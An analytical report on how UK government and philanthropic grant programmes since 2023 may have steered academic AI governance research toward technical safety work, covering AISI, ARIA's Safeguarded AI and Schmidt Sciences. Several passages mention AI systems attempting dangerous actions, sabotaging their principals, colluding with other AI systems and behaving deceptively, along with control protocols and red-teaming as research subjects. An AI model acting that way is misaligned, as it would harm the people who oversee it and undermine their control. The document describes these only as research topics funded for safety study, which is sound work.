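# How government and philanthropic grant programmes have steered academic research on AI safety governance since 2023

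## The programmes and the claim about them

AI governance researchers at universities and research institutes study the laws, institutions and political choices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). They draw on political science, law, economics and philosophy. Their field borders on AI safety, a mainly technical field whose researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Both fields were small until 2023 and relied heavily on private donors. Since then the UK government and several philanthropies have offered academics new grants for work on AI safety, chiefly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Schmidt Sciences, an American nonprofit.

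Critics say these funders have steered the field because their calls for research proposals drew academics toward evaluation (testing what AI systems can do and how they behave) and other technical questions, leaving less attention for who holds power over AI and who gains or loses from it. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what academics were studying before the funding arrived.

### The field before 2023

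The best baseline is *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who then directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. Dafoe distinguished safety research, which concerns how to build AI, from governance research, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. He sorted the governance questions into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. Studying the "technical landscape" is like finding out the price and strength of steel, studying "AI politics" is like dealing with the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and studying "ideal governance" is like drawing up the master plan.

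The clusters on politics and ideal governance both cover questions of power and distribution. Dafoe asked whether autonomous weapons would let a dictator repress a population without the army's consent, and whether digital advisers might instead strengthen citizens against the state. He expected AI to widen inequality, because digital products favour a few large sellers and because income would shift from labour to capital, which fewer people own. He wrote that researchers should measure job losses and inequality and look for remedies. On relations between countries, he asked whether a few firms would capture most of the value of AI, and whether governments could negotiate a global tax system to prevent a race to the bottom. The pages on ideal governance extend to constitutional design, meaning who may make which decisions and by what voting rules.

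Dafoe's document shows what one leading scholar thought worth asking, and is weaker evidence of what academics were doing. He wrote for people who give priority to extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. He called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his document and among people working on the subject, and said that the application of political science to AI governance "remains neglected". A shortage of political work after 2023 could therefore have begun earlier. Dafoe also judged domestic politics, including inequality and jobs, generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) arrives within ten years. A researcher who accepted that reasoning and came to expect such AI soon had a reason to avoid those questions, whatever funders wanted.

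Donors also influenced the field before the new programmes began, and one donor's preferences carried great weight. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, supplied most of the money for AI safety in those years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which uses a data set of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, refers to a "one-donor field". By its figures, Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also committed $55 million over five years to found a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

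### Who the funders are

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It grew out of a government taskforce from April 2023. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that have no regulatory powers and focus mainly on safety evaluations. AISI uses grants to draw outside researchers to problems within its remit, and it tells applicants that their results could inform its model testing and policy advice.

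Ministers set the limits of that remit. The minister in charge of DSIT told the UK Parliament that AISI's work does not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". The department funds work on that subject through other schemes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge, so AISI's grants are only part of what the department supports.

ARIA is more independent of ministers. It is a public body with its own statute, the ARIA Act 2022, and a mission to back high-risk research. Science|Business' *How UK's new innovation agency works* puts its investment funds at £800 million. DSIT sponsors ARIA, and the Secretary of State chose its first chief executive and appoints non-executive members of its board. But under DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA rather than ministers sets the portfolio of programmes, and people with technical expertise allocate money to projects.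 ARIA must publish the recipients of its programme funding unless national security prevents it, but it is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have no legal right to ask it who applied unsuccessfully.

ARIA's design includes a technical purpose. Nora Ammann, who directs the agency's AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that an ARIA programme seeks to unlock "a scientific or technical capability" that would probably not appear without the agency. Even a good study of who ought to control AI would struggle to meet that description.

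Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences, a private nonprofit, in 2024. It chooses its subjects without any minister's approval. In *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), it said it was entering the field because of a shortage of money. Michael Belinsky, who leads the programme, said that philanthropy, commercial laboratories and governments all underfund the science of AI safety. The organisation added that university researchers lack the resources to contribute. It offered its first grantees computing support from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models, both of which are most useful to people who run experiments.

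### From call to award

A call opens with a scope text, in which the funder names the problems it wants researchers to study. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, is a clear example of the later steps. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants first send an expression of interest and a statement that they are eligible. AISI draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted applicant then works with a "research sponsor" from the institute's staff for about two weeks to revise and complete the full proposal. AISI decides within four weeks of receiving it. Winners sign a grant agreement, hold a first meeting with the institute within two weeks, and receive their money monthly in arrears as they report on milestones.

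The funder can influence the research at each of these steps. The scope text affects who applies, and the sponsor can reshape a project before anyone judges the final version. AISI also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition sensibly guards against paying for work already under way, but it also gives every applicant a reason to say that the grant changes their plans. Application forms are therefore poor evidence of what the money changed.

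Some funders define the scope of their calls more strictly than others. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the agenda behind Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call, lists questions as guidance and allows proposals that match none of them word for word, as long as they advance the scientific aim of the relevant section. ARIA starts from a thesis by the programme director, divides it into technical areas and issues separate calls for them. It reserves the right to make no awards in a given round of the cybersecurity call that was open on its *Safeguarded AI* page in December 2026.

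### The main programmes

AISI and ARIA were both set up in 2023 and first invited academics to apply for funding in 2024. AISI announced its first scheme that May, in partnership with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder (AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, 2024). The institute uses "systemic AI safety" to mean protecting the social systems and infrastructure in which AI is deployed.

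The largest grants are more than ten times the size of the smallest. The Challenge Fund gives at most £200,000 per project, while ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences' first 27 grants averaged about $370,000. Its main 2026 call offers up to $5 million, and *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes a smaller pilot alongside it.

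| Date | Funder | Programme | Sum and grant size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2024 | ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59m for the whole programme | Mathematical and software methods for proving that AI systems are safe, with one call for the social sciences |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute, with UKRI | Systemic AI Safety Grants | 20 exploratory projects | Risks from AI in infrastructure and society |
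| February 2025 (awards) | Schmidt Sciences | AI Safety Science | $10m over 27 projects | Testing and evaluating large language models |
| March 2025 | AI Security Institute | Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 a project | Cyber-attacks, misuse, safeguards and related security problems |
| July 2025 | AISI and partner funders | Alignment Project | £15m at launch | Making AI systems behave as their developers intend |
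| May 2026 (deadline) | Schmidt Sciences | Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1m, or $1m to $5m | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced systems |
| May 2026 (deadline) | Schmidt Sciences | AI interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1m | Detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models |
| May to July 2026 | ARIA | Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity | £2.5m to £3.5m for building teams, £2m to £3m for the testing team | Security software with machine-checked proofs |

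The money in the table goes to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute's own budget is separate and much larger. The institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year, compared with a little over £15 million in grants in total. It employs more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) links to the institute's testing, research and development of technical standards.

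Totals that mix grants with budgets exaggerate how much new money academics could apply for. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its figures include $159 million for AISI and count the taskforce that preceded it. Most of that money never went through a call for proposals. It may still have affected universities, since AISI recruits some of its staff from academic laboratories.

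### Kinds of research

The claim that these programmes have steered research depends on where one draws the line between technical and other work. Technical research is work on AI systems themselves, or on the mathematics and software that make them safe. In a typical case, Oxford academics lead two projects in the Safeguarded AI programme, where nine UK teams are developing methods to give quantitative guarantees of an AI system's safety (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Evaluation is the branch of technical research that tests what a system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. At the University of Virginia, Stephen Turner and colleagues are using a $3.4 million Hewlett Foundation grant to examine whether AI systems' benchmark scores reflect real capability in a biology laboratory (UVA School of Data Science,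 *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

Sociotechnical researchers study AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them. ARIA supports six sociotechnical teams, with members from economics, law, policy, social science and philosophy. The teams ask how the programme's technical specifications and checks could fit with social values and effective governance.

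Political research covers who decides on AI, by what right, and how others check that power. For example, *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), which predates AISI, proposes that political scientists map how AI is coming under global governance, explain why that governance takes the form it does, and judge it against ideals of democracy and justice. Distributive research covers who gains from AI and who loses, in jobs, pay, ownership and access. The UK government entered this area in October 2026, when HM Treasury announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry.

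Some work is hard to classify as either technical or governance research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines its field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". This would include a method for checking whether a company has kept to a legal limit on computing power. The method serves a political decision, but the researcher who devises it does not ask who should set the limit, so it is technical research by the definitions above. The tilt toward technical subjects will look smaller if such papers are counted as governance than if they are counted as engineering.

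### Three meanings of steering

Steering, in its broadest sense, is any effect of a grant programme on what academics study. Critics of the new programmes often fail to distinguish between these effects, though some warrant much more concern than others.

Selection occurs when a funder pays for work that some researchers already wanted to do, so that more of it gets done. For example, a computer scientist who has tested language models for years wins a grant and tests more of them. To establish selection, one would compare the winners' earlier publications with the text of the call, and ideally compare the winners with rejected applicants. A list of technical winners is not enough, because most of the applicants may have been technical too.

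Redirection occurs when a researcher changes topic or method because funding is available. For example, a labour lawyer who used to write about dismissal might start auditing hiring software after reading a call for proposals. Publication records from before and after the award would show the change of subject but not its cause. A better test compares grant winners with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. If both groups moved toward evaluation at the same pace, the grant did not cause the shift. The call might still have caused it, since the unsuccessful applicants read it too, so researchers' own accounts of why they changed course are also evidence.

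The most serious charge is displacement, which means that other research shrinks because people, posts or money have moved to the topics with funding. Evidence for it would have to show that political or distributive work, or the posts and grants that support it, fell below the level it would otherwise have reached. A falling share of papers is weak evidence, because the political share also falls if the number of political papers doubles while the number of technical papers grows tenfold.

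The distinction affects what funders should do. If the programmes have only selected research, the critics' complaint amounts to saying that nobody has paid for a matching programme on power and distribution, and the remedy is to create one. If they have redirected research, the problem would lie in the wording of the calls. If they have displaced it, universities would share responsibility with funders. Araujo and colleagues record a related criticism that the first AI safety institutes specialise too narrowly and may neglect fairness and bias. This criticism concerns the institutes' own work, and it could be right even if their grants had no effect on anyone else's.

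All three effects could also have arisen because academics changed their minds. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, as "very fringe". The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the stronger models that followed gave them reasons to reconsider during the same years that the new programmes opened. Technical safety research would therefore probably have grown after 2023 even without the grants, and separating the two causes requires comparing academics who had access to the money with those who did not.

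## What the AI Security Institute's calls asked for

Between October 2024 and July 2025, AISI narrowed what it asked academics to study. When it opened the Systemic AI Safety Grants, it suggested research questions on subjects that included jobs, market structure and democracy. Less than five months later it launched the Challenge Fund, whose advertised priorities covered none of those subjects. Under the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, academics could propose policy research only if it addressed the risk of AI systems acting against human intentions. Funding rose with each programme, from £4 million for the opening round of systemic grants to £5 million for the Challenge Fund and £15 million for the Alignment Project at its launch.

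### Systemic AI safety

In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it had so far concentrated on the misuse of AI models and the accidental harm they might cause. It wanted to widen its work because the danger also depends on the systems and infrastructure around a model. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, contrasts systemic safety with model safety, which includes testing models for harmful capabilities and developing technical measures to reduce the risk.

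AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses AI-generated misinformation to show which projects were eligible. Researchers could apply for funding to help people trust genuine digital content, even when AI output is often unreliable, but not to train models to make more accurate statements. This rule excluded most of the technical research AISI itself was doing, so on paper its first call was for sociotechnical work.

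AISI based the idea of systemic safety on two existing fields. One was sociotechnical research on AI, for which it cited a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues on evaluating generative AI. The other was safety science, a branch of engineering that aims to make whole systems and infrastructure safer, which Dobbe had applied to AI in 2022. AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* also cited 2024 work on how societies could adapt to advanced AI. The two fields lead to different questions. A sociotechnical researcher may ask which patients a hospital's AI system serves badly and who had a say in buying it, while a safety engineer is more likely to ask how the hospital would cope if the system failed. The call allowed both kinds of question, but most of those AISI suggested resemble the engineer's.

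AISI wanted projects on how AI might affect the economy, critical infrastructure, and sectors such as education, media, law and health over the next two to five years. Applicants could study weak points, gather new data, or test ways of making institutions more resilient. The institute suggested five cross-sector topics and ten sector-specific ones, and encouraged applicants to propose their own.

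Several of the suggestions concerned politics or how AI's benefits and harms are distributed. AISI asked how market structure affects the risks of advanced AI, and how existing "power dynamics" shape people's reliance on it. It asked how insurers could better price harms that fall on specific communities. It also asked what would encourage firms to use AI to complement workers instead of replacing them, making people across the income range more valuable to employers. It noted concerns that AI in farming, water and energy could concentrate production and control in fewer hands, and suggested research on trust in democratic processes.

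In most of these suggestions, AISI treats power and distribution as sources of risk to manage. It asked how market structure affects systemic risk, which a study of who collects the profits would answer only indirectly. It also asked how to monitor and reduce the risks of centralised control over food or energy, but not who should have that control. The question about jobs comes closest to research on distribution for its own sake. None of the suggestions is about what gives anyone the right to decide to deploy AI.

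AISI also favoured technical results. It told applicants that the programme aimed to create "technical methods, tools and knowledge" that would help it and its partners protect society, and it hoped that governments would quickly take up the tools. It published a model problem statement about people's reliance on AI for legal and medical information. The statement said that public bodies lack standard measures of appropriate reliance, and that scenario studies of advanced AI still lack the numerical modelling used in climate science. An applicant who followed this model would promise metrics and simulations, so it was less useful as a guide for an ethnographer or a legal historian.

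The call therefore gave researchers more reason to change their methods than their topics. A labour economist who already studied AI and jobs could apply without changing subject, so a grant to that economist would select existing work rather than redirect it. The call was more likely to redirect scholars who usually write critiques or histories, because they would have had to offer an intervention or a monitoring tool.

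### The change of name and the Challenge Fund

The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. In its suggestions for the systemic grants, AISI had warned that AI in the emergency services could reinforce social biases, and had asked whether biased transport systems affect urban planning and access to services. But the minister in charge of DSIT places bias outside the focus of AISI's work.

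The UK government's language changed between two press releases. *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, from October 2024, presented the systemic grants as a way to protect society from deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks. In it, Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, welcomed researchers from a wide range of disciplines. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, from March 2025, did not mention deepfakes or misinformation. It referred to national security, strengthening "UK defences" and the institute's "renewed security focus", and Hogarth described two of the fund's subjects as key open questions in "technical AI safety". In both releases, the government promised that safer AI would win public trust, speed up adoption and so help the economy to grow.

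The priorities of the Challenge Fund were mostly technical. According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, the guide for applicants listed four:

- safeguards against misuse of AI
- the design and evaluation of control protocols, which are procedures for restraining AI systems
- alignment of AI's goals and actions with human intentions
- resilience in systems and infrastructure

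The last of these continued the systemic theme. The government named financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as places where AI might fail or be open to misuse, but did not repeat the earlier suggestions about workers, market structure or democracy.

Scholars of those subjects could still apply, because AISI described the fund as broad and welcomed proposals on other topics relevant to the "safe and secure development" of AI systems. A political scientist, for example, could have argued that competition between companies makes development less safe. A study of how the gains from AI are divided between workers and shareholders would have been harder to fit in, since its findings would matter even if every system were secure. The government also wanted applicants with "clear, tangible security solutions", a harder requirement for researchers who mainly offered explanations.

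About three months after the launch, when it had received more than a hundred applications, AISI published a new version of the priority areas that matched its in-house research agenda more closely. It said it was responding to applicants who had asked for clearer guidance. Such guidance saves applicants from writing hopeless proposals, but it also gives them a stronger reason to choose topics that AISI's staff already work on.

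The change of name explains only part of the contrast between the two calls. AISI had focused on models before May 2024, so the systemic grants were the exception and the Challenge Fund returned to its usual subjects. The schemes also had different purposes from the start, and a fund for security research would have looked technical under either name. The fate of the remaining systemic money matters more. The government had said the whole programme was worth £8.5 million, and AISI had told applicants that the first round would identify directions for larger grants. After that round, AISI listed the scheme as closed on its grants page and gave no date for another. A larger second phase would have been the obvious next source of money for someone who had won a small grant to study AI in the workplace.

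### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with the possibility of more. AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the project to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. People in the field call work on the first AI control and work on the second alignment. AISI divided the research agenda by academic discipline and ordered the sections roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

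In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) welcomed people who were just beginning to explore AI alignment and said that progress would need experts who had never considered it before. One prospective applicant asked whether AISI would accept non-technical proposals, such as studies of international relations, governance and policy. AISI answered in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that these were welcome as long as they fitted the project's priorities and met the selection criteria.

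That condition excluded most political research. A study of how governments could verify that a company had tested its systems for dangerous behaviour might have qualified, but not one of whether a handful of companies should be allowed to build such systems, unless the answer reduced the chance of a system misbehaving. Research on who gains and loses from AI fitted even less well. A perfectly obedient AI system could still put people out of work or enrich a few shareholders, and the Alignment Project was not for studying those effects.

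The systemic grants and the Alignment Project are easiest to compare on economics. For the systemic grants in 2024, AISI cited labour economists and asked how technology affects workers. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's agenda, asked economists to model an AI system as a player in a game, with its own aims and choice of actions, and then to find rules under which that player would behave well.

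One branch of this work is information design, the study of how a well-informed party decides what to reveal. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model, a sender chooses what a receiver will learn in order to influence the receiver's decision. AISI treated the AI system as the sender and a human as the receiver, and asked whether limiting the form of the message would give the AI an incentive to reveal more. It noted that, unlike in most economic models, the people who train an AI system can change its preferences after seeing what it does.

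Another example comes from contract theory, where economists often study a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent and cannot fully observe what the agent does. Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract is best for a cautious principal who does not know all the actions open to the agent. The agent receives a fixed share of the output and the principal keeps the rest, so any action that raises the agent's pay also raises the principal's income. The result assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could do the principal severe harm. AISI noted that this assumption is unsafe for AI, and asked what arrangement is best when the principal must weigh a lower chance of harm against a less useful system.

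AISI also asked how to model agents with limited computing power, and how AI systems might cooperate or collude if they could read parts of each other's code. These are serious problems that economists have suitable tools to study. But the models contain no workers, consumers or rival firms whose gains anyone could compare. The principal is a single party with one set of interests. Political scientists would want to know who that party is and what happens to people whose interests differ from its own, but the models start with those questions already settled.

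For economists, the Alignment Project was therefore a stronger incentive to change topic than the systemic grants had been. A theorist of employment contracts could apply the same mathematics to AI systems, while a researcher who studied wages had no comparable route. It is unclear from the agenda whether many economists made the change, or whether those who did would otherwise have studied inequality.

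### How procedure shapes a proposal

AISI's own staff became more involved in proposals after the systemic grants. The table compares who could apply and who handled the proposals.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could lead a project | UK universities and eligible UK organisations | Universities and non-profits worldwide | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide |
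| Published criteria | Innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable | Fit with AISI's remit, likely impact, need for the grant | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity |
| First review | Outside reviewers | AISI | AISI's research sponsors |
| Redrafting with AISI staff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final choice | AISI, advised by an expert panel | AISI | A selection board, advised by a separate panel |

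The systemic grants had the most independent review, which was run by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI. UKRI's online survey, *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme*, let people volunteer as reviewers for a week of assessments starting on 28 November 2024. The reviewers came from outside UKRI and AISI, and the organisers reserved the right to draw lots for some shortlist places, which would have reduced the influence of reviewers' tastes. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 reviewers chose a shortlist of 82 proposals. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, assessed those proposals before AISI made the final choice.

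That choice gave AISI the final decision, since it could weigh the panel's advice against the programme's objectives. AISI's choice of partners may also have favoured technical research. EPSRC funds engineering and the physical sciences, and AISI did not name UKRI's social science council as a partner, though its suggested topics included labour markets and democracy. But open recruitment could have brought in social scientists as reviewers, so the council's absence is only weak evidence of a technical bias.

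According to AISI's *Systemic Safety Grants*, applicants to that scheme could not revise a proposal after submitting it. Under the two later schemes, shortlisted applicants revised their proposals with a research sponsor. For the Alignment Project, AISI said that sponsors would advise on a proposal's scope, objectives, methods, risks and budget, and would check that it met the project's standards. The same group of sponsors had already judged the first-stage applications.

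An academic might propose to interview nurses about how they challenge an AI system's recommendations, and a sponsor might suggest adding an experiment that measures how often the nurses catch the system's errors. The advice could improve the research, and the academic would be free to refuse it, but few people turn down a suggestion from the organisation that will decide on their grant. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel for the Alignment Project to prevent them from advocating for applicants they had helped. This protects fairness between applicants but does not undo the influence sponsors have already had on the proposals. Comparing first-stage applications with final proposals would show how often sponsors turned political or social research toward technical questions.

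The Alignment Project's five criteria, all of which a proposal had to meet, also favoured some kinds of work. In *How to apply*, AISI counted policy recommendations among the useful outputs and asked applicants to consider the needs of industry or regulators. A study of how to enforce a safety rule could meet these requirements more easily than an argument that regulators serve the wrong interests. The accompanying guidance was stricter and required tangible outputs "in line with the Research Priorities". But AISI had no preference between theory and experiment, and it accepted research papers as final products, so applicants did not have to build software to win a grant.

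AISI's requirements made it harder for newcomers to win funding. AISI asked each team for its five most relevant previous outputs. It refused to pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already, so a philosopher or lawyer could not use the grant to retrain in machine learning. Joining a team that included technical researchers was easier. These requirements limited how far the money could redirect individuals, and they make it more likely that the grants selected people who already had most of the required skills.

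The timetable was also short. Applicants to the Alignment Project learned the first-stage result about a week after the deadline, and successful applicants had roughly four weeks to finish a full proposal. AISI preferred projects to begin within about two weeks of a signed agreement. It recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, though those under the wider coalition could last up to two years. It promised some flexibility for recruitment and ethical approval, but a team that already had staff and data could still start more easily than one that needed months to gain a trade union's trust or obtain a company's records.

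Payment terms affected who could afford to take part. When the Challenge Fund opened, AISI planned to pay winners, in normal cases, only after it had approved a project's final report. After hearing from applicants, it switched to monthly payments in arrears, which it said would especially help smaller organisations. The Alignment Project had monthly payments from the start, subject to reports on milestones. Milestones are harder to write for an open-ended historical or theoretical study than for a series of experiments, because the researcher may not know in advance what each month will produce.

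### The Alignment Project's funders and its second round

AISI led the Alignment Project but shared the cost with other organisations. At the launch these were Amazon Web Services (AWS), the AI company Anthropic, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI, Schmidt Sciences, and two private funders, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The UK government announced in February 2026 that OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million and that Microsoft had also joined (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By then the total was more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, for about 60 projects in eight countries.

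The government did not publish sums for Microsoft, Anthropic or AWS. Part of AWS's contribution was computing power, which is more useful for training models than for studying legislation. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) did disclose what it gave. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that it was supporting four Canadian projects with $165,000 each for a year and a possible second year. The projects draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

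Company money steers research mainly if companies can influence which projects win, and the rules allowed them some influence. According to AISI, each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so the five published criteria may not have been the only ones used. The coalition's seven-member advisory board consisted of four computer scientists (including Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser), a psychologist, a scientist from Google DeepMind and the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. None held a post in politics, law or economics. That suits a project about the behaviour of AI systems, but it left the board with little expertise for judging the governance proposals that AISI had said it would accept.

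In February 2026 the government announced that a second round of the scheme would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave applicants the same date. AISI later wrote on its Alignment Project site that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to run other academic grant programmes and told researchers to watch its grants page, but did not name a successor. In October 2026 the government promised AISI an extra £120 million, which could help pay for a successor, though the Treasury did not tie the money to a new call for academics.

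## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme from one person's technical idea and looked for teams to build the parts. This left less room for political research than the AI Security Institute's approach, which was to name subjects that concerned it and invite academics to propose projects on them. ARIA set aside a strand for the social sciences, Technical Area 1.4 (TA1.4), but budgeted just under 6% of the total for it. In November 2025, ARIA changed the direction of the surrounding programme.

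### The original idea

In the thesis that ARIA published in February 2024, David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued that evaluation is limited because testers can ask an AI model only a finite set of questions. If they get a dangerous answer, they know the model has a problem, but after a run of harmless answers they still know little about the questions they did not ask. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke dangerous outputs, has the same limit. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical proof that would cover every situation in which an AI system might plausibly have to work.

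The method has four steps:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a *world model*. This is a mathematical description of the setting in which the AI system will work, including what the experts do not know about it.
2. They write a *safety specification*, which defines harm and sets an upper limit on its probability.
3. Developers train an AI system, the *controller*, to propose actions in that setting.
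4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller will meet the specification if the world model is right. It records the proof as a *certificate*, which a simple program then checks.

Operators deploy the controller only if the checker accepts the certificate, an arrangement Dalrymple called a "gatekeeper". The checker must confirm that P(harm | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C that the world model allows. One specification in the thesis requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Nobody has to trust the AI system that found the proof, because even a proof that is very hard to find can be easy to check. People do have to trust the world model, so Dalrymple wanted teams of humans to audit it.

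Dalrymple suggested balancing an electricity grid as an early use. A hypothetical town has a wind farm, a gas plant that could supply the whole town by itself, and a battery, kept fully charged, that can add 10 megawatts immediately. The operators must set the gas plant's output an hour ahead. Their world model forecasts the demand that the wind farm will not meet. According to the model, the real figure exceeds the forecast by more than 15 megawatts in at most one hour in 10,000. Their safety specification limits the probability of a blackout in any given hour to one in 10,000.

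The controller proposes running the gas plant 5 megawatts above the forecast. With the battery, the town can then absorb an error of 5 + 10 = 15 megawatts. Only a larger error could cause a blackout, and under the model the chance of such an error is at most one in 10,000, so the checker accepts the proof. If the controller matched the forecast exactly to save fuel, the margin would shrink to 10 megawatts. The model has no separate limit on how often errors between 10 and 15 megawatts occur, so no proof would be possible and the checker would reject the plan. The accepted proof does not cover a storm that brings down the power lines, because the model does not include storms.

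Even this small example involves political choices. A limit of one in 10,000 allows a blackout about every fourteen months. Someone had to decide that this was acceptable, and that a blackout counts the same whether it hits a hospital or a warehouse. The extra gas costs money, and the customers who pay for it may not be the ones who suffer most when the power fails. Mathematicians can prove that a controller stays within the limit, but they have no special authority to set it. Dalrymple warned that safety specifications "may not be adequately informed by all affected stakeholders".

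### Technical areas and calls

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. Scaffolding (TA1) covered the mathematical language, software and interfaces that people would use to write models and check proofs. Machine Learning (TA2) covered the AI systems that would help write the models, find the proofs and act as controllers. Applications (TA3) covered trials in fields such as energy, transport and healthcare. The table shows the main calls for which ARIA published a budget.

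| Call | Date | Budget | Awards planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1, mathematical theory | Closed May 2024 | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 10 to 16 |
| TA1.4, socio-technical integration | Opened October 2024 | £3.4m | 2 to 6 |
| TA1.2 and TA1.3, software and interfaces | Opened February 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 |
| TA2, machine-learning organisation | Opened June 2025, later cancelled | £18m | 1 |
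| Cybersecurity | Opened May 2026 | £20m | 3 to 6 teams of builders and 1 of attackers |

Much of this money was not meant for university departments. ARIA mainly wanted software development organisations for the software and interfaces. It also refused to fund "notions of AI safety that do not include formal quantitative guarantees". A computer scientist who tested language models was therefore no more eligible for that £14.2 million than a political scientist. ARIA's early calls were overwhelmingly technical, as critics of the new funders say, but contrary to those critics' claims, they did not draw academics into evaluation.

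For the £18 million award, ARIA barred universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards, though a university could help create a separate non-profit. Bidders had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. Their proposals could include up to 40 pages on how the new organisation would run itself, including its legal form, board powers and staff incentives, but only 10 on technical plans. ARIA clearly thought it mattered who would control powerful AI. But it wanted the founders of one organisation to design their own rules, so a governance scholar could contribute mainly by joining or advising a bid.

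The two calls best suited to academics were those for mathematical theory and the social sciences (TA1.4), which had almost equal opening budgets. TA1.4 was a small share of the programme's £59 million, but a substantial part of the money that university researchers could realistically compete for in 2024.

### TA1.4 and the social sciences

In the first version of the thesis, ARIA placed its social-science work under machine learning and called it the "Sociotechnical gate". Diverse stakeholders would discuss acceptable risks, and the same processes would extend to "go/no-go decisions about any new deployment, release, or publication". Later in 2024 ARIA moved the work to TA1, explaining that every application would need it and that ARIA expected to fund several academic groups who would publish openly, whereas TA2 would be a single project under tight security.

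The call opened on 15 October 2024, and applicants had until 2 January 2025 to submit a four-page proposal. ARIA asked for teams from "the economic, social, legal & political sciences" and offered up to 18 months of funding. It promised another £1 million for a second phase, which would have raised the strand's share of the programme to about 7.5%.

Several of the suggested problems concerned collective decision-making. ARIA asked what tools would help representative groups deliberate on safety specifications, and how to reach a compromise when their aims conflict irreconcilably. In the grid example, a hospital might want fewer blackouts while a factory wants cheaper power, and a bargaining rule would turn their preferences into a single limit. ARIA also wanted to adapt a curve used in nuclear energy and aviation, which plots the frequency of accidents against the number of people they kill,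 so that the public could say which risks from AI it would accept. Other questions concerned accountability to society and the governance of organisations that develop AI.

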